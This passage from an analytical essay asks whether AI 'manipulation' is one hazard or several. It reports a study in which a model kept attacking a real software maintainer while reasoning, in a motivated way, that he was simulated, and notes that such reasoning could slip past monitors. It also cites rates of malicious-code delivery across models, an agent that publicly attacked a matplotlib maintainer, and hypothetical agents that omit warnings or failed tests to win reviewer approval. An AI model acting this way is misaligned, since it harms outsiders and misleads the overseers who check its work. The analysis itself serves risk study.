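If the model thought the maintainer was a character in the test, it is less clear that it tried to manipulate anyone. It had called its targets "personas" during the run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

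After about four edits, the model usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when allowed to continue the task, it kept attacking, and with 16 edits it still attacked in every replay. With an added section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

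Such reasoning can also weaken oversight. Developers often monitor models by reading their reasoning, and a false but innocent-sounding explanation can make an attack look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring program would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason. The same reasoning can therefore endanger outsiders and mislead overseers, even if the model isn't trying to influence its overseers.

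This suggests that the alignment hazard is broader than its usual definition. An AI system may have a reason to influence anyone who can block its task, whether or not that person oversees it. Anthropic describes another such incident, in which a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected an AI agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

Training models differently might reduce this behaviour, as it might in case C, but the evidence is unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell whether those models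 are better behaved or only better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

In July, the maintainer's alertness was the remedy that worked. AISI has since begun tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These measures would also limit an agent trying to mislead its overseers, but they would do nothing about the guilt trip in case A.

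### A model slanted towards its own citizens

A government or developer can also slant the answers a model gives to people in its own country. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods used to make models safe work just as well for this purpose. A developer can filter the text a model learns from, reward answers that favour one viewpoint, or add hidden instructions when the model is in use.

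China has gone furthest in their account. Rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes developers test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Ball and Hackemann also give American examples. The Trump administration has pressured companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and Grok's tone soon changed.

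People will disagree about which of these changes count as slanting a model. Supporters of the American policy could say that it removes a slant, and every developer has to choose some values for its model. Ball and Hackemann try to avoid this dispute by limiting "misuse" to changes that violate internationally recognised human rights and changes that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

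Suppose a government orders every chatbot in the country to describe a new dam favourably. A woman asks one of them whether she should sign a petition against the dam. It accurately tells her about the electricity and jobs the dam will bring, but leaves out the villages that the reservoir will flood. Readers of the news site in case B get the same kind of one-sided selection, and many philosophers would judge the two cases the same way.

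The standard security formula doesn't cover the chatbot, because a country's own government isn't a foreign adversary. The alignment formula doesn't cover it either, because the woman has no authority over the model, and the people who do are getting what they asked for. The model may be perfectly corrigible, and making it more obedient would make the slant more reliable.

The three remedies don't work well here. Investigators may easily identify a government that passed a public law, but that government won't impose sanctions on itself. Changing the training incentives is up to the people who want the slant. Disclosure would help, but a woman who learns that her chatbot is biased still needs another source of information. Ball and Hackemann therefore recommend competition between different models, better auditing and public education.

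Domestic censorship can also slant the answers foreign users receive, even if the censors were thinking only of their own citizens. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models censor some of their answers when people write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has influenced so much of the text available in it.

The cases of the dam and the software maintainer count against the argument's conclusion because they suggest that there are more than three hazards, not that there is only one. They also suggest that the number three comes from which fields happen to have written definitions.

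### The case for one hazard

Somebody could accept all these differences and still think the three definitions describe variations on one hazard. The most practical argument for this view is that all three kinds of manipulation may depend on a single ability. A model that is good at predicting what will influence people could write the companion app's guilt trip, choose the stories in case B and word the report in case C. If so, making models less persuasive would reduce all three kinds at once.

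Persuasive ability may be a shared cause of several hazards. That is a good reason to measure it once and give everyone the results, though Google DeepMind currently uses the measurements in its framework mainly to assess misuse. The hazards may still need separate safeguards, because what prevents one might not prevent another.

The ability also matters less in some cases than the argument suggests. The agent in case C needed almost no skill to leave a line out of a report. AISI was alarmed that Mythos 5 had tried to persuade the maintainer, even though it failed. A model might be very persuasive without ever deceiving its overseers, or it might deceive them constantly but do it clumsily.

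Another argument is that a single operation can involve all three kinds of manipulation. Suppose a foreign government wants companies in another country to use software with a hidden flaw, so it fills hundreds of fake technology websites with praise for the software. A company's AI agent reads them and recommends the software. The agent also finds two warnings about the flaw but leaves them out, because earlier reviewers approved its recommendations more often when they contained no warnings. A reviewer approves the purchase.

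This case is a covert operation by an adversary, it ends with an AI system steering its overseer, and it misdirects the reviewer's reasoning. But it needed two independent causes, the government's websites and the agent's habit of leaving out warnings. The agent would have had that habit without the websites, and the reviewer would have seen the warnings despite the websites if the agent had reported everything it found.

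The two causes also require different work. Security analysts could trace the websites, and the company's engineers could change how they reward the agent. Police and firefighters may both respond when a burglar sets fire to a house, but burglary and fire are still different hazards. The analysts and engineers should still talk to each other, since either group might notice the operation first.

A more philosophical argument is that a concept can be unified even if its cases share no common feature, as in Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster concept. The differences between the three definitions would then be no reason to split the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly says that philosophers should accept trickery and pressure as irreducibly different forms of manipulation only reluctantly, after a serious attempt to find what they have in common.

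Both points are about the concept, and one can accept them without accepting that there is only one hazard. "Poisoning" is a useful concept that covers snake bites, lead paint and poisonous mushrooms, but nobody would try to prevent all three with the same programme. Philosophers also have a reason to be reluctant to split a concept, since splitting it too early may lead them to miss an explanation of why its cases belong together. Safety planners lack this reason, because splitting a hazard too finely only gives them a longer list, and they can merge the entries later.

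### One wrong, several hazards

A middle position is that "manipulation", like "fraud", names one kind of wrong that can arise from several hazards. Someone who fakes a romance to get a widow's savings and someone who fakes invoices to get a hospital's money commit the same kind of wrong, because both gain by deceit. But they have different victims, and banks, dating sites and hospital accountants have to take different precautions.

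This position fits much of the evidence. It explains why all three fields chose the same word and why the philosophers' formula overlaps with the other two. It also explains why that formula specifies no actor or target, since a definition of a wrong doesn't normally need to. The maintainer and the woman who asked about the dam can both complain of that wrong, although neither case fits the usual security or alignment formula.

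Its main weakness is that philosophers don't agree on what the wrong is, or whether there is one. On Gibert's view, each case of wrongful manipulation infringes some other right, and that right might differ between cases A, B and C. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. According to the encyclopedia entry, he calls manipulation a "social lubricant" and counts many harmless acts as examples, such as using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities and smooth a conversation. If he is right, "manipulation" doesn't name a kind of wrong, although "wrongful manipulation" still might.

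The wrong and the hazards can also occur separately. Some companies use a second AI model to check an agent's work. If the checker has no interests of its own, an agent that misled it might wrong nobody, but it would still have escaped oversight. Conversely, the man in case A may have wronged his friend slightly without creating a hazard worth listing.

With these exceptions, the middle position seems the best of the three, because it lets philosophers keep asking what makes manipulation wrong without making engineers or diplomats wait for the answer.

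### How the bare word records false agreement

Many organisations keep a risk register, which lists things that could go wrong and gives each one a score and a responsible person. Suppose a company's register has an entry called "Manipulation by AI". A philosopher, a security analyst and an alignment researcher each rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it is to cause serious harm, and all three answer 4. The company records an average of 4 and complete agreement.

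But the philosopher was thinking of companion apps, the analyst of foreign news sites and the alignment researcher of agents that mislead their reviewers. If someone had asked about these separately, the ratings might have been very different:

| | Companion apps | Foreign news sites | Agents misleading reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Security analyst | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Alignment researcher | 1 | 3 | 4 |
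| Average | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

None of the three averages reaches 4, and on every item the experts differ by at least two points. The single entry could also lead to the wrong action. If the company gave it to the communications team, and that team started labelling AI-written posts, managers might wrongly believe that someone was dealing with the agents too. The bare word can also hide agreement, because two experts who would rate all three items identically might rate "manipulation" differently if they had different items in mind.

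The word "manipulation" is used ambiguously in published expert exercises. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. In one passage, they list "manipulation" beside sycophancy among the harmful things that agents do. In another, they warn that one agent's "failure, manipulation, or misconfiguration" could cause failures in other agents that depend on it, and here the word seems to mean something done to an agent.

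If two workshop participants had each written "manipulation" on a card, meaning different things, a facilitator could easily have put both cards in the same pile. A careful reader can work out the difference from the context, however, and the workshop didn't produce a scored register.

A register can avoid the problem by describing each hazard in a sentence of this form: *an actor gets a target to do or believe something by some means, which damages something*. An entry might read, "An AI agent gets its reviewer to approve faulty software by leaving failed tests out of its report, which exposes customers to financial loss." The next table breaks down five such entries.

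| Actor | Target | Means | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app | Its users | Making them feel guilty about ending a conversation | Less time with friends and family |
| A foreign government | Another country's voters | Accurate but one-sided news from a site with a hidden owner | Voters choose without knowing who selected their information |
| An AI agent | The reviewer who can stop it | Leaving failed tests out of its report | Faulty payment software and weaker oversight |
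| An AI agent | An outside software maintainer | Posing as several people who want a change approved | Malicious code reaches the software's users |
| A government | Its own citizens | Ordering developers to leave unwelcome facts out of chatbots' answers | Citizens find it harder to judge their government |

The experts can rate the last two entries without first deciding whether they are manipulation. They may still disagree about how likely each entry is, but they will mean the same thing by it. The wording also makes it easier to see who should act. The company could give both entries about AI agents to the engineers who control what its agents can do, and leave the foreign news site to its security team.

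Separate entries make the register longer, and someone could keep dividing them almost without end, for example by listing guilt and flattery separately. A company can limit this by merging entries when the same people would deal with them in the same way. It can also keep "manipulation" as a search term, so that an engineer who reads about fake accounts in one entry can find the others.
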